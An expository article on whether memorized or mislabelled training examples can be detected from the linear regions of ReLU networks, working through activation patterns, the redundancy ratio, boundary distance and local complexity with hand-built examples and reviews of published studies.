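# Detecting memorized inputs that a trained network handles as isolated special cases

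## What it means to memorize an input, and how a network divides its input space

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the object they show. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs agree with the labels. The network does this mostly by learning patterns that many examples share, which is why it also does well on new inputs. But large networks have far more weights than training examples, and they can also fit an example individually. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) notes that standard image-recognition methods reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection, even when all the labels are random and no shared pattern connects them to the photographs.

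Researchers call this memorization. It matters for privacy because a memorized example may be someone's medical record, and for security because someone who can alter the training data may be able to plant an exception in the network. One idea for finding such examples uses geometry. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into pieces and apply one simple formula inside each piece, so an example that the network handles as an exception might sit in a piece of its own.

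### Linear regions and activation patterns

The pieces come from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies the ReLU to every entry of the result. For a given input, each unit is therefore either on (positive output) or off (zero). The list of these states, written as a string of 1s and 0s, is the input's activation pattern.

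Now hold the pattern fixed. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, give a short derivation of what follows. The ReLU step in each layer amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix S, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A network with two hidden layers then computes

f(x) = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

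While S₁ and S₂ stay the same, this expression multiplies out to the affine map f(x) = Ax + b, where A = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁ and b collects the bias terms. The set of inputs that share a pattern is called a linear region. A and b are constant within a region and can change only where some unit switches on or off. Each unit contributes one linear inequality, so the region is a convex polyhedron, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves for networks of any depth.

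*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example network with two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases. The first layer's units receive x, y and −y. At the input (1, 3) these are 1, 3 and −3, so the first two units are on. The second layer's units then receive 2, 3 and 0, so only the first two are on, and the output is 2 − 3 = −1. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the activation pattern is 110110. Every input with y > x > 0 has this pattern, and the output throughout that wedge is −x. At (3, 1), on the other side of the diagonal, the first unit in the second layer is off, so the pattern becomes 110010 and the output becomes −y.

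Six units allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns on paper, but this network produces only seven. Such a shortfall is typical. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number of patterns in a freshly initialized network is at most the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, however deep the network is. (For a photograph with thousands of pixel values, that limit is still astronomically larger than any training set.)

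"Linear region" has several meanings in the literature. Stargalla and colleagues list six definitions that are not equivalent, and by these the little network above has anywhere from three to seven regions. The high counts come from counting activation patterns, including patterns that occur only along a line or at a point. The low counts come from merging pieces where the network computes the same function. Detectors that use regions generally identify them by activation pattern. The choice seldom matters much in practice. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats the two notions as coinciding for all weight settings except a set of measure zero.

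Linear regions differ from decision regions, which are connected sets of inputs that receive the same predicted class. Inside each linear region, a classifier computes one affine score per class and outputs the class with the highest score, in the formulation of *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018). The two highest scores can tie along a line through a linear region, so the predicted class can change within it. Neighbouring linear regions with different formulas can also produce the same class, and a decision region usually spans many of them. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) draws both kinds of region for a small network that separates a disc from the ring around it. The boundary between the two classes is straight inside each linear region and changes direction only where it crosses into another.

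### A bump built for one point

A network that gives one training point its own region is easy to build by hand. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 8, and the correct label is blue below 4 and red above. A score of x − 4, with positive scores meaning red, classifies these inputs correctly. A linear term that bypasses the ReLU units can supply this score. There are sixteen training points, one at every half unit except 4 itself, and the point at 2 is mislabelled as red. The score there is −2, so the network predicts blue, which is correct but doesn't match the training label.

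Four ReLU units can repair this without disturbing any other point. They add a flat-topped bump around the position a:

B(x) = (h/δ)[relu(x − a + ε + δ) − relu(x − a + ε) − relu(x − a − ε) + relu(x − a − ε − δ)].

Here h is the height of the bump, ε is half the width of its flat top and δ is the width of each sloping side. With a = 2, h = 3 and ε = δ = 0.1 it becomes

B(x) = 30[relu(x − 1.8) − relu(x − 1.9) − relu(x − 2.1) + relu(x − 2.2)].

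At x = 2 the bracket is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0 + 0 = 0.1, so the bump adds 3 and the total score is −2 + 3 = 1, which means red. At x = 1.5 all four units are off and the bump adds nothing. At x = 3 all four are on, but they cancel: 1.2 − 1.1 − 0.9 + 0.8 = 0. The whole line now looks like this:

| Interval | Activation pattern | Total score | Training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | 0000 | x − 4 | 4 |
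| 1.8 to 1.9 | 1000 | 31x − 58 | 0 |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | 1100 | x − 1 | 1 (the mislabelled one) |
| 2.1 to 2.2 | 1110 | −29x + 62 | 0 |
| above 2.2 | 1111 | x − 4 | 11 |

The interval from a − ε to a + ε is a linear region made for one point. A detector that searched for linear regions with exactly one training point would find the wrong label and raise no false alarms. The decision regions don't match the linear regions. The score is positive from about 1.87 to 2.14, so the red decision region around the mislabeled point covers one whole linear region and parts of two others, and the last linear region in the table contains both blue and red inputs.

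*Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (2022) uses the same construction for an unrelated purpose and bounds the weights it needs. Steeper sides require larger weights, so halving δ doubles the 30 to 60. In higher dimensions, the region is a slab instead of an interval, and four units can still single out a training point if its projection onto some direction differs from that of every other training point.

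Training may not produce a bump like this. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies regression on a line with noisy labels. Of all the networks that fit every training point exactly, the one with the smallest weights bends at most once between neighbouring training points. The hand-built bump bends twice between 1.5 and 2, so it cannot arise there. Instead, the network has spikes that overshoot the data, and the worst ones form where two training points with different labels lie extremely close together. The result is only suggestive for networks in use, since nobody yet understands well which solution ordinary training tends to reach in this setting, though other researchers have seen similar spikes after gradient descent. If the function bends once in every gap, essentially every training point has an interval to itself,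 whatever its label, so it is not unusual for a point to be alone in its region.

### Regions as units of interpretation

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposes regions, which it calls polytopes, as the basic units for explaining what a network has learned, in place of single neurons or directions in activation space. Two regions that share a boundary have patterns that differ in one unit. Unless that unit has unusually large weights, the network transforms inputs in both regions in nearly the same way. It can therefore handle inputs of similar meaning alike by placing them in nearby regions, which is a more general reason to think that regions might carry meaning.

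Black and colleagues tested several predictions. In the image classifier InceptionV1, region boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network. They also predicted that as one scales the activations up or down, the predicted class would change where boundaries are dense, but this held only partly. They write that they are "not sure" whether the approach is worth its complexity.

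Their unit of meaning is a group of neighbouring regions rather than a single region. This matters for memorization because a region with one training point may compute almost the same function as the region next to it. The bump is an exception because its large weights make the slope jump from 1 to 31 at its left edge and back to 1 at the top. Counting the training points in each region does not measure that jump.

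### What "special case" can mean

People who call a training example a special case may have quite different things in mind.

- The network gives the example its label only because that example was in the training set. This is Feldman's sense of memorizing a label: train again without the example, and the new network is unlikely to predict it. (Retraining many times turns this into a score.)
- The example is alone in its linear region. This is a fact about geometry, and it holds or fails for one particular trained network.
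- A trigger switches on a behaviour that is otherwise absent, as when a small sticker in a photograph changes the predicted class. This is a backdoor, and it can affect every input that contains the trigger.

In the bump example, a memorized label and a single-point region occur together only because the example was built that way. The question is whether a single-point region in a trained network indicates a memorized label or a backdoor.

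There is evidence that memorization does not require a separate mechanism. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-digit addition with wrong answers in 5% of the training sums. Early in training, the models gave the correct answer to nearly all of the corrupted sums, although they had never seen those answers. Later they switched to the wrong answers in the data. Even then, a simple readout at one intermediate layer still recovered the first digit of the correct sum about half the time. One layer later, the memorized digit had replaced it almost completely. In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the models' internal state, the models became worse at recalling memorized wrong answers, which would not happen if they were using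 a plain look-up table. The models had fitted the wrong labels by slightly shifting computations they already used for everything else. These are small models on artificial tasks, and the experiments did not count linear regions, but they show that a label can depend on a single example without the network treating that example as an isolated case.

### Examples to test a detector on

Three kinds of training example help distinguish the detectors. A mislabelled example has a wrong label, which nothing else in the data supports if many similar examples are labelled correctly. A rare example has a correct label but few similar examples. A near-duplicate is almost identical to another training example.

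Memorizing rare examples can improve accuracy. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, many of them very rare. One subpopulation might be birds of one species photographed from one angle. In his numerical illustration, with 50,000 samples from 50,000 possible types, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their type, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. A single sample isn't enough to show whether its type will matter later, so the best learner memorizes useless outliers along with useful rare examples. Someone who wants to delete labelling errors therefore needs a detector that can distinguish them from rare examples, not just one that finds memorization.

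Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. A network trained without one copy still learns the label from the other, so it may differ little from a network trained on both, even if that network memorized the pair. The two copies may also share a linear region, in which case neither is the only training input there.

Ordinary datasets do not come with a list of the examples a network has memorized, so researchers make one by replacing some labels at random, recording which ones they changed, and training a network until it fits them. Such points "can only be predicted correctly through memorization" (*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). To test a detector, researchers use it to rank the training set and count how many of its top candidates are on the list.

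Real labelling errors are not random, though. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), three paid workers labelled each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At least one worker gave a wrong label for 40% of the images, and majority voting still left 9% of the labels wrong. The workers mostly confused similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles, and their errors depended on the particular image as well as its class.

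This matters because a network can learn a systematic error as a pattern. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) trained 1,500 networks on these human labels, each time leaving out a random 30% of a chosen set of right and wrong labels. They then repeated the procedure with synthetic errors. The networks predicted a noticeable group of the human errors even when they had not trained on them. For example, some deer that workers had labeled as horses formed a tight cluster of similar images. Those labels are wrong but not memorized, because each had support from the others. The networks often failed to fit the synthetic errors at all, so a randomly changed label is a known case of memorization only once the network predicts it.

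A detector can still do well on human errors, at least at the top of its ranking. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by how much each one adds to the variety of directions in which the training examples pull the last layer's weights. With half the labels changed at random, 95% of the top hundred images were mislabelled, where chance would give about half. Mislabelled images also scored far above correctly labelled images that the network fitted poorly, so the method was not just picking out hard images. On the version of the human labels with 40% wrong, about 94% of the top hundred were mislabelled. But each ranking covered 2,048 images, so roughly 800 of those had wrong human labels, and most of them fell outside the top hundred.

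## Counting the training points in each linear region

The simplest detector that uses the partition looks for single-point regions directly. It doesn't need a list of all the network's linear regions, which would be hopelessly long, because an example's activation pattern already identifies the region it is in. The procedure is:

1. Run every training example through the trained network and write down its activation pattern, one bit for each ReLU unit.
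2. Group the examples whose patterns agree in every bit. The examples in a group share a linear region.
3. Flag every example that has a group to itself.

In the bump network from the previous section, this flags only the mislabelled point.

The redundancy ratio measures how much the training examples share linear regions. If n examples fall in m regions, the ratio is (n − m)/n. It is zero when every example has its own region and close to one when many examples share a few regions. The bump network has sixteen training points in three regions, so its ratio is (16 − 3)/16, or about 0.81.

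The ratio understates the fraction of examples that share a region with another example, because a region with s examples adds only s − 1 to the numerator. A pair, for example, adds one rather than two. The true fraction lies between the ratio and twice the ratio, so a ratio of 0.1 means that 10 to 20% of the examples share a region and the other 80 to 90% are alone in theirs.

### Nearly every example is alone

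He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, introduced this ratio and measured it on two collections of small images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. Each has another 10,000 images for testing. They trained nine convolutional networks of standard designs, five on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, and the ratio was almost zero in all of them. Nearly every training image had a linear region to itself. (Hence the title: a good hash function gives each item in a database a code of its own, and here the activation pattern serves as the code.)

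To see where this breaks down, they trained 115 networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, with widths from 3 to 100 units. The ratio was nearly 1 in the narrowest networks. Three units allow only eight patterns, so the ratio for 60,000 images must be above 0.999. As the networks got wider, the ratio fell to almost zero.

They also trained 200 networks with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The ratio on the training images was about 0.1 at the narrowest width, ten units per layer, and fell as the layers got wider. So even with fifty units in total, at least 80% of the training images were alone in their linear region. Weight decay, gradient clipping and batch normalization, which are common ways to regularize or stabilize training, made comparatively little difference. He and colleagues describe a regime in which the ratio is almost zero and barely changes with more units, more data or longer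 training, and they say much of current classification practice falls within it.

An image that is alone in its linear region can still have an activation pattern similar to those of other images. He and colleagues classified images from their activation patterns alone, giving each image the most common label among the training images with the most similar patterns. This was 98.6 to 99.5% accurate for the five MNIST networks, so a digit that is alone in its region usually has many images of the same digit in nearby regions. As Black and colleagues argued, a network tends to treat nearby regions in almost the same way, so an image can have its own region without being treated as a special case.

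### How few units it takes

We should expect this result whatever the network has learned. Suppose a network has k units, each of which is on for half of all inputs, independently of the others. Two examples then agree on any given unit with probability 1/2, and on all k units with probability 1/2ᵏ. A training set of 50,000 examples contains 50,000 × 49,999 / 2 pairs, or about 1.25 billion, so the expected number of pairs with the same pattern is about 1.25 billion divided by 2ᵏ.

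| Units (k) | Possible patterns | Expected pairs that share a pattern | Examples that are alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | about 19,000 | 47% |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | about 1,200 | 95% |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 1.2 | over 99.99% |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 0.001 | practically all |

This calculation doesn't involve labels or training. Twenty coin flips per example are enough to isolate 95% of the training set, and forty will almost certainly isolate every example. Real networks have far more units than that. The first layer of a ResNet-18 that He and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 applies 64 filters across a 32-by-32-pixel image, which gives up to 65,536 on-or-off states.

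Real units are neither balanced nor independent. If a unit is on for only one input in ten, two random examples agree on it 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and it takes about 140 such units to separate examples as well as 40 balanced ones. Correlation between units can increase the number needed even more. In the narrowest CIFAR-10 networks, which have fifty units, independent, balanced units would have put no two images in the same region. The measured ratio of about 0.1 is roughly what eighteen independent, balanced units would produce. Most of the fifty bits were therefore redundant, but a network with thousands of units can still separate the examples when most of its bits are redundant.

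The calculation also shows that whether an example is alone in its region depends on the other examples in the dataset. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so a tenth of the data gives about a hundredth as many pairs. With k = 20, 5,000 examples would form only about twelve matching pairs. An example can therefore be alone just because the dataset lacks a similar one, even though the network and the region are the same.

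### Unseen images and untrained networks

A sign of memorization should be absent where memorization is impossible, and He and colleagues measured the redundancy ratio in two such cases. The first was the test set, 10,000 images that the networks never trained on and so cannot have memorized. In sufficiently wide networks, the ratio among these images was also almost zero.

The other case was an untrained network. With one hidden layer and random weights, it already gave MNIST images a ratio of almost zero. He and colleagues' explanation is similar to the coin-flip calculation. Random weights cut the input space into random pieces, and if the pieces are small enough, nearly every image gets its own. Before training, the partition is unrelated to the task, and the network's patterns were poor at identifying the digit.

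These measurements are strong evidence against reading isolation as memorization, but training could still isolate some examples beyond this background level. The ratio was near zero at the start of training and fell steadily over the epochs (passes through the data) that He and colleagues recorded, so training must first have moved some images into the same regions and then separated them again. That later separation could in principle come from the network fitting its examples one by one.

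Their experiments with different amounts of training data suggest that more data makes the partition finer around images in general, not only around individual training images. They trained networks on random samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10, from ten images up to tens of thousands, and kept the number of training steps comparable. The networks that saw more images had lower ratios on the training sample, even though a larger sample gives more chances for two images to match. These networks also had lower ratios on the test images. The test set was the same size throughout, so the partition must also have become finer around images the networks had never seen.

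Not every kind of input is isolated. When He and colleagues fed random points to their trained MNIST networks, the ratio was above 0.8. They suggest that training shrinks the regions around real data and leaves distant ones much as they were. In support of this, they measured the length of regions along random directions, and the regions around real images were typically shorter. Yet the random points came from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and a digit with a hundred fully white pixels lies at distance 10. So the random points were also much closer to one another than the images were, which could by itself put many of them in the same region. (How finely a network divides the space around a particular example, its local complexity, is a separate measurement.)

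### What happens if one flags every lone point

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, of which 99% are alone in their regions and 500 are memorized. The detector flags the 49,500 examples that are alone, ruling out only 500. Even if the flagged examples include all 500 memorized ones, the precision (the share of flagged examples that are memorized) is 500/49,500, or about 1%. Picking examples at random would also give 1%.

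For half of the flags to be right, no more than 500 of the 49,500 ordinary examples, about 1%, could be alone in their linear regions. The networks above isolate nearly all of them. A smaller network would isolate fewer points, but it would also have less capacity to memorize.

Looking only at the strongest cases doesn't help, because an example is either alone in its linear region or not. A graded version would rank examples by how many bits separate their activation patterns from the nearest other pattern in the training set. This would probably favour inputs that look unusual over inputs with unusual labels. A photograph of a deer labelled "horse" can look like any other deer, and the label influences the activation pattern only through its effect on the weights during training.

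The detector would also miss any memorized near-duplicates that share a region.

### Networks with random labels to fit

If memorization creates single-point regions, a network that has to memorize many random labels should have more of them. He et al. gave random labels to 10, 20 or 30% of the MNIST training images and trained networks with one hidden layer of 3 to 100 units. They report that the patterns still separated the images and grouped them by class, but both properties became "relatively worse".

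A higher redundancy ratio is worse, so if the remark applies to the ratio, more images shared a region when the networks had more random labels to fit. This is the opposite of what the memorization reading predicts. But the remark covers two properties at once, and wrong labels would worsen grouping by class anyway. He and colleagues also don't report how many random labels these small networks fit, and only the fitted labels count as memorized. The safest conclusion is that random labels did not produce an obvious increase in isolation.

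A more extreme test used images made of random pixels, which give a network very little shared structure to draw on. After 500 epochs, a network with 100 hidden units was still at 11% accuracy, about chance for ten classes, so there was no memorization to examine.

Hanin and Rolnick had already counted activation patterns under random labels, but along lines through input space. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on MNIST, randomizing varying fractions of the labels. They counted the linear regions crossed by a line through the origin and a randomly chosen digit, averaging over 100 such lines and 40 training runs. Their theory predicts about as many regions along a line as the network has units, here 96, and the counts stayed close to that throughout training. Randomizing more of the labels increased the counts only slightly.

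They repeated the experiment on random points in the plane with random binary labels, a task with almost nothing to learn except individual answers. In the plane, one can count every region, and the theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 at the start. The count grew during training, and it grew more when there was more to memorize, up to the largest task, which the network essentially failed to learn. But it never exceeded a small multiple of its initial value.

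Hanin and Rolnick explain why large increases are unlikely. To add many regions along a line, a unit has to switch on and off repeatedly, so its input must swing back and forth across the switching point. That takes either very steep slopes or a careful arrangement of many weights, and gradient-based training seems to have difficulty finding either. There may also be little need for new regions, because if most images already have their own before training, a network can fit a wrong label by changing the slopes in existing regions.

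These counts don't measure the same thing as the detector. A line through the input space mostly passes through areas with no training images, and we can't tell from a slightly larger total whether the extra regions lie around the randomized examples. The result does show, at least for these small networks, that training doesn't create many new regions for each memorized label.

### Do training data really occupy few regions?

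A more recent result seems to contradict the finding that nearly every example is alone in its region. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) reports that training data occupy a small number of regions. The paper studies regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, and counts the activation patterns that contain at least one training point. This count is the m in the redundancy ratio.

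Their networks had one hidden layer of 512 units and no biases. The inputs were 2,048 points on a four-dimensional surface inside a 100-dimensional space, and the targets were sums of sine waves at five frequencies, with ten training runs for each. They found that the number of occupied regions was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights (51,712).

That comparison leaves open whether the training points are isolated. The 2,048 points can occupy at most 2,048 regions, which is already 25 times fewer than the 51,712 weights, even if every point is alone in its region and the redundancy ratio is zero. But if "orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of a hundred, there were at most 517 occupied regions. The average occupied region would then hold at least about four points, and the ratio would be at least 0.75, which would be a real difference from the image classifiers.

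Such a difference would not be surprising. Units whose weights point in the same direction switch on and off together, so they add no regions, and training on a smooth target may align many of them. Kharel and colleagues cite theoretical work in which as few as four regions are enough, under strong assumptions about the data. The inputs also vary in only four directions, while photographs vary in many more. So whether examples are alone in their regions may depend on the task and on how training arranges the units, as well as on the number of units.

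Their theory also uses the number of occupied regions in an upper limit on the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on fresh data. The limit is tighter when fewer regions are occupied, and it also depends on how quickly the network's gradients change within each region. The count is therefore somewhat informative about the network as a whole, but the theory does not connect a point being alone in its region with overfitting to that point.

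### Regions with data and regions without

Instead of counting the examples in a region, one can ask whether regions with training data have a different shape. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, looked at how many neighbours each region has, where a neighbour is a region on the other side of one of its faces. They proved that if the input has d dimensions, the average over all regions is at most 2d, however wide or deep the network is. (The theorem covers fully connected networks and all weight settings except a set of measure zero.)

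They then compared regions with and without data in three trained networks. Listing regions is expensive, since the program has to solve an optimization problem for every unit to find out which neighbours exist, so they kept the networks small:

- For house prices in California, the network had eight inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units.
- For CIFAR-10, they took only the last two hidden layers, of 64 units each, and treated the ten numbers that enter those layers as the input.
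- For MNIST, they took the last three hidden layers, of eight units each, with an input of five numbers.

They listed every region of the MNIST network but stopped after 8 million regions for the other two. They then located 10,000 training points and added any regions containing them that the search had missed.

In all three networks, the regions with training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours (10 for MNIST, 16 for house prices and 20 for CIFAR-10). In the MNIST network, the data came to lie in these well-connected regions gradually during training. Gaines and Bi do not have a full explanation.

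The high neighbour counts may be a selection effect. A point is more likely to land in a large region than in a small one, and large regions may tend to have more faces. Separating this from an effect of training on particular examples would require the same counts for held-out points, but the comparison includes only training points. High neighbour counts are common among regions with data, so they offer no obvious way to pick out the few that hold a memorized example.

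Gaines and Bi also found that, in both classification networks, regions with data were more likely than other regions to be unbounded, meaning that they extend to infinity in some direction. This does not fit well with the idea that an exception sits in a small region of its own. They suggest that a classifier may concentrate its complexity between the classes, where it has to draw a boundary, and leave much of the data in the outer regions. For house prices, where the network has to match a number at every point, the regions with data were less likely to be unbounded.

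The MNIST network also shows that the count depends strongly on which units one includes. Gaines and Bi used only 24 units at the end of that network. In a separate experiment, networks of the same shape (five inputs and three hidden layers of eight units) had about 37,000 regions on average after training on artificial data. If the MNIST network has a similar number, its 56,000 training images cannot each have a region to themselves, and the redundancy ratio must be at least about a third. This is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that nearly every MNIST image was alone in its region, because their networks had far more units.

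### Counting in a late layer

This raises the question of whether the detector should also use only the last layers. A drawback of using the complete pattern is that two examples share a linear region only if they agree on every unit in every layer, so if the first layer separates them, no later layer can put them back in the same region.

He and colleagues measured the ratio for one layer at a time in networks with five hidden layers of 40 units, trained on CIFAR-10. It was almost always zero for the first layer and rose with each layer towards the output. Layers of equal width can produce the same number of patterns, so the rise must come from what the layers compute. Later layers gather the images into fewer groups. The patterns in the last layer alone identified the class about as well as those of the whole network.

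A lone point in the last layer is therefore less common, and it might be stronger evidence of memorization. The addition experiments of Du and colleagues give some support for this, since a memorized wrong answer displaced the correct one only late in the computation. An exception might similarly stay with its class through most of the network and separate from it near the end.

But a network that has fitted a wrong label might do the reverse. To classify the mislabelled deer as a horse, the last hidden layer may give it much the same activations as it gives to horses, and the image may then share a pattern with some of them. The detector would then miss the image because the network had memorized it so thoroughly. Rare examples with correct labels could also have a last-layer pattern to themselves, since there are few similar examples to share it.

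The activation pattern of a single late layer also does not identify a linear region. Two inputs can have the same pattern in that layer but different patterns in earlier ones, and the network may then apply different affine functions to them. Gaines and Bi avoided this problem by treating the last layers as a separate network whose input is the output of the earlier layers. The resulting regions are linear regions in the space of internal representations, not in the space of images.

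The result would also depend on when training stopped. He and colleagues found that longer training affected single layers much as it affected the complete pattern, so late-layer ratios also fell over time. The fall could come from the network gradually fitting individual examples, but it could equally come from the general refinement that shows up on test images.

None of these four studies checks lone points against examples that a network is known to have memorized. He and colleagues came closest, because they chose which labels to randomize in their label-noise runs, but they reported the ratio only for the whole training set. A simple test would be to randomize some labels, train the network until it predicts them, and compare the share of lone points in each layer among the randomized examples, the correctly labelled ones and a held-out set. The count would be useful for finding wrong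 labels only if randomized examples were lone points much more often than rare but correctly labelled ones.

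## How finely the input space is divided around a training point

An example that is alone in its linear region may sit in the middle of a wide region or in a thin one between many boundaries. Counting single-point regions doesn't distinguish these cases, but measuring the region's size or the example's distance to the nearest boundary can. In the bump network from the first section, the boundaries lie at 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2. The mislabelled point at 2 is 0.1 from the nearest boundary, and its region is 0.2 long. Every other training point is at least 0.3 from any boundary, in a region at least 1.8 long. Ranking the points from smallest to largest by either measure would put the mislabelled point first. Both measures are harder to compute and interpret in a trained network.

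### Boundary distance and region diameter

Inside one linear region, each unit's value before the ReLU is an affine function of the network's input, z(x) = a·x + c. The unit switches on or off at the hyperplane z = 0, which lies at distance |z(x)|/‖a‖ from x. The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance from x to the edge of its region. This also holds in deep networks. Hanin and Rolnick show that a later unit's boundary bends only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, so it is flat within the region.

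The drawback is that the answer depends on a single unit, and in a wide network some unit is almost always close to switching. If 1,000 units receive values that follow a bell curve around zero, the value closest to zero is typically within about a thousandth of a standard deviation of it. Nearly every input therefore lies very close to a boundary, and which input lies closest is partly luck.

Region diameter, the largest distance between two points of the same region, is hard to compute in many dimensions, so the practical substitute is the region's length along a random line through the training point, which He and colleagues measured. A long, thin region has a large diameter even though every point in it is close to a boundary. Some regions are unbounded, including regions that contain training data in Gaines and Bi's networks, so ranking examples by diameter could leave many tied at infinity.

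### Counting the boundaries near a point

Local complexity uses many boundaries at once. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate it for an input x as follows:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, v₁ to v_P, and a small radius r.
2. Form the 2P points x ± rv, two for each direction. These are the corners of a small diamond-shaped neighbourhood of x.
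3. Pass the points into the first layer and count the units that receive a positive number at some of the points and a negative number at others. The boundary of each such unit must cut through the neighbourhood.
4. Apply the ReLU, pass the results into the next layer and count again. Continue to the last hidden layer and add up the counts.

Their usual settings are P = 25 and r = 0.005, so each input needs 50 points.

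A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each is small enough to work through by hand. For the point (1, 0.1), with r = 0.2 and the two coordinate axes as directions, the four corners are (1.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1), (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.1).

| Unit | What it receives | Values at the four corners | Signs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit A | x | 1.2, 0.8, 1, 1 | no |
| Layer 1, unit B | y | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 | yes |
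| Layer 2, unit C | relu(x) − relu(y) − 0.8 | 0.3, −0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | yes |
| Layer 2, unit D | relu(x) + relu(y) − 2 | −0.7, −1.1, −0.7, −1 | no |

The local complexity at (1, 0.1) is therefore 2. At (3, 1) it is 0, because no unit changes sign. The nearest boundary to both points is unit C's, which is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, from the first point and about 0.85 from the second.

The count is exact for the first layer, because a hyperplane cuts the neighbourhood only if it separates some of its corners. Later layers receive a bent version of the neighbourhood, but the method still represents it by its corners alone, so the count becomes approximate. Humayun and colleagues found that the layers of a convolutional network distort the neighbourhood little for radii up to 0.014. They also found that, in a small MNIST network, the counts followed the same course during training as the exact numbers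 of regions.

The count for a single image is also noisy because the directions are random. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions a random direction runs almost parallel to any given boundary. With 25 directions, the corners typically fall on both sides of a flat boundary only if it passes within about 0.08r of the image. The count therefore includes only a random sample of the nearby boundaries. This matters little for an average over many images, but ranking single images would require repeated runs with new directions.

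The counts also depend on the radius. In the bump network, a radius of 0.25 gives the mislabelled point a count of 4 and every other point a count of 0. At 0.05 all the counts are 0, and at 0.5 the points at 1.5 and 2.5 each get a count of 2.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* replaces the fixed neighbourhood with random noise in the biases, which shifts every boundary slightly. The local complexity at x is then the expected density of boundaries there, approximately

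f(x) ≈ Σᵢ E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))].

The sum runs over the units that can affect the output at x. zᵢ is the input to unit i before its bias is added, and ρᵢ is a bell curve centred on the value at which the unit switches. A unit contributes most when it is close to switching and its input changes quickly with x.

Neither version measures how much the network's output changes at a boundary. Making the hand-built bump a thousand times lower would leave the boundaries in place and the local complexity unchanged, but the network would no longer fit the wrong label. A high count shows that the network could bend sharply near an example, but it may bend very little.

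### A fall, a rise and a second fall

Humayun and colleagues developed their count to study grokking, in which a network's performance on new inputs improves long after it has fitted its training data. They followed the average count around training images and found three phases. It fell after initialization, then rose, generally until the network fitted its training labels, and much later fell again. (The first fall is missing in some settings, for example when the initial weights are unusually large.)

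One of the networks had four layers of 200 units and was trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. The second fall began after about 10,000 steps, at about the same time as the network began to correctly classify adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors.

The count around random points fell too, so the region boundaries had not moved from the images into empty space. Humayun and colleagues computed the exact partition on flat slices through three training images and found that the region boundaries had gathered along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In another MNIST network, they counted the regions in four windows of equal area. The two windows at the decision boundary contained about 123,000 and 88,000 regions, and the two away from it contained about 33,000 and 32,000.

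Such changes can happen while the total number of regions stays nearly constant, as it did during training in Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST experiments. Humayun and colleagues, who call the late movement region migration, do not know why it happens so late. Where the regions move is consistent with Gaines and Bi's suggestion that a classifier concentrates its complexity between the classes. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* reproduces the late drop on 1,000 MNIST images and proves bounds on local complexity that depend on the size of the weights. These bounds may explain why weight decay tends to lower local complexity, but the paper leaves how local complexity changes during training as an open problem.

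The phases seriously complicate detection because the expected signal changes direction. While the boundary count was rising in the fully connected MNIST networks, it could be higher around training images than around test images, but during migration it could drop below the test level. A detector that looks for unusually many boundaries might therefore work at one point in training and select the wrong examples at another.

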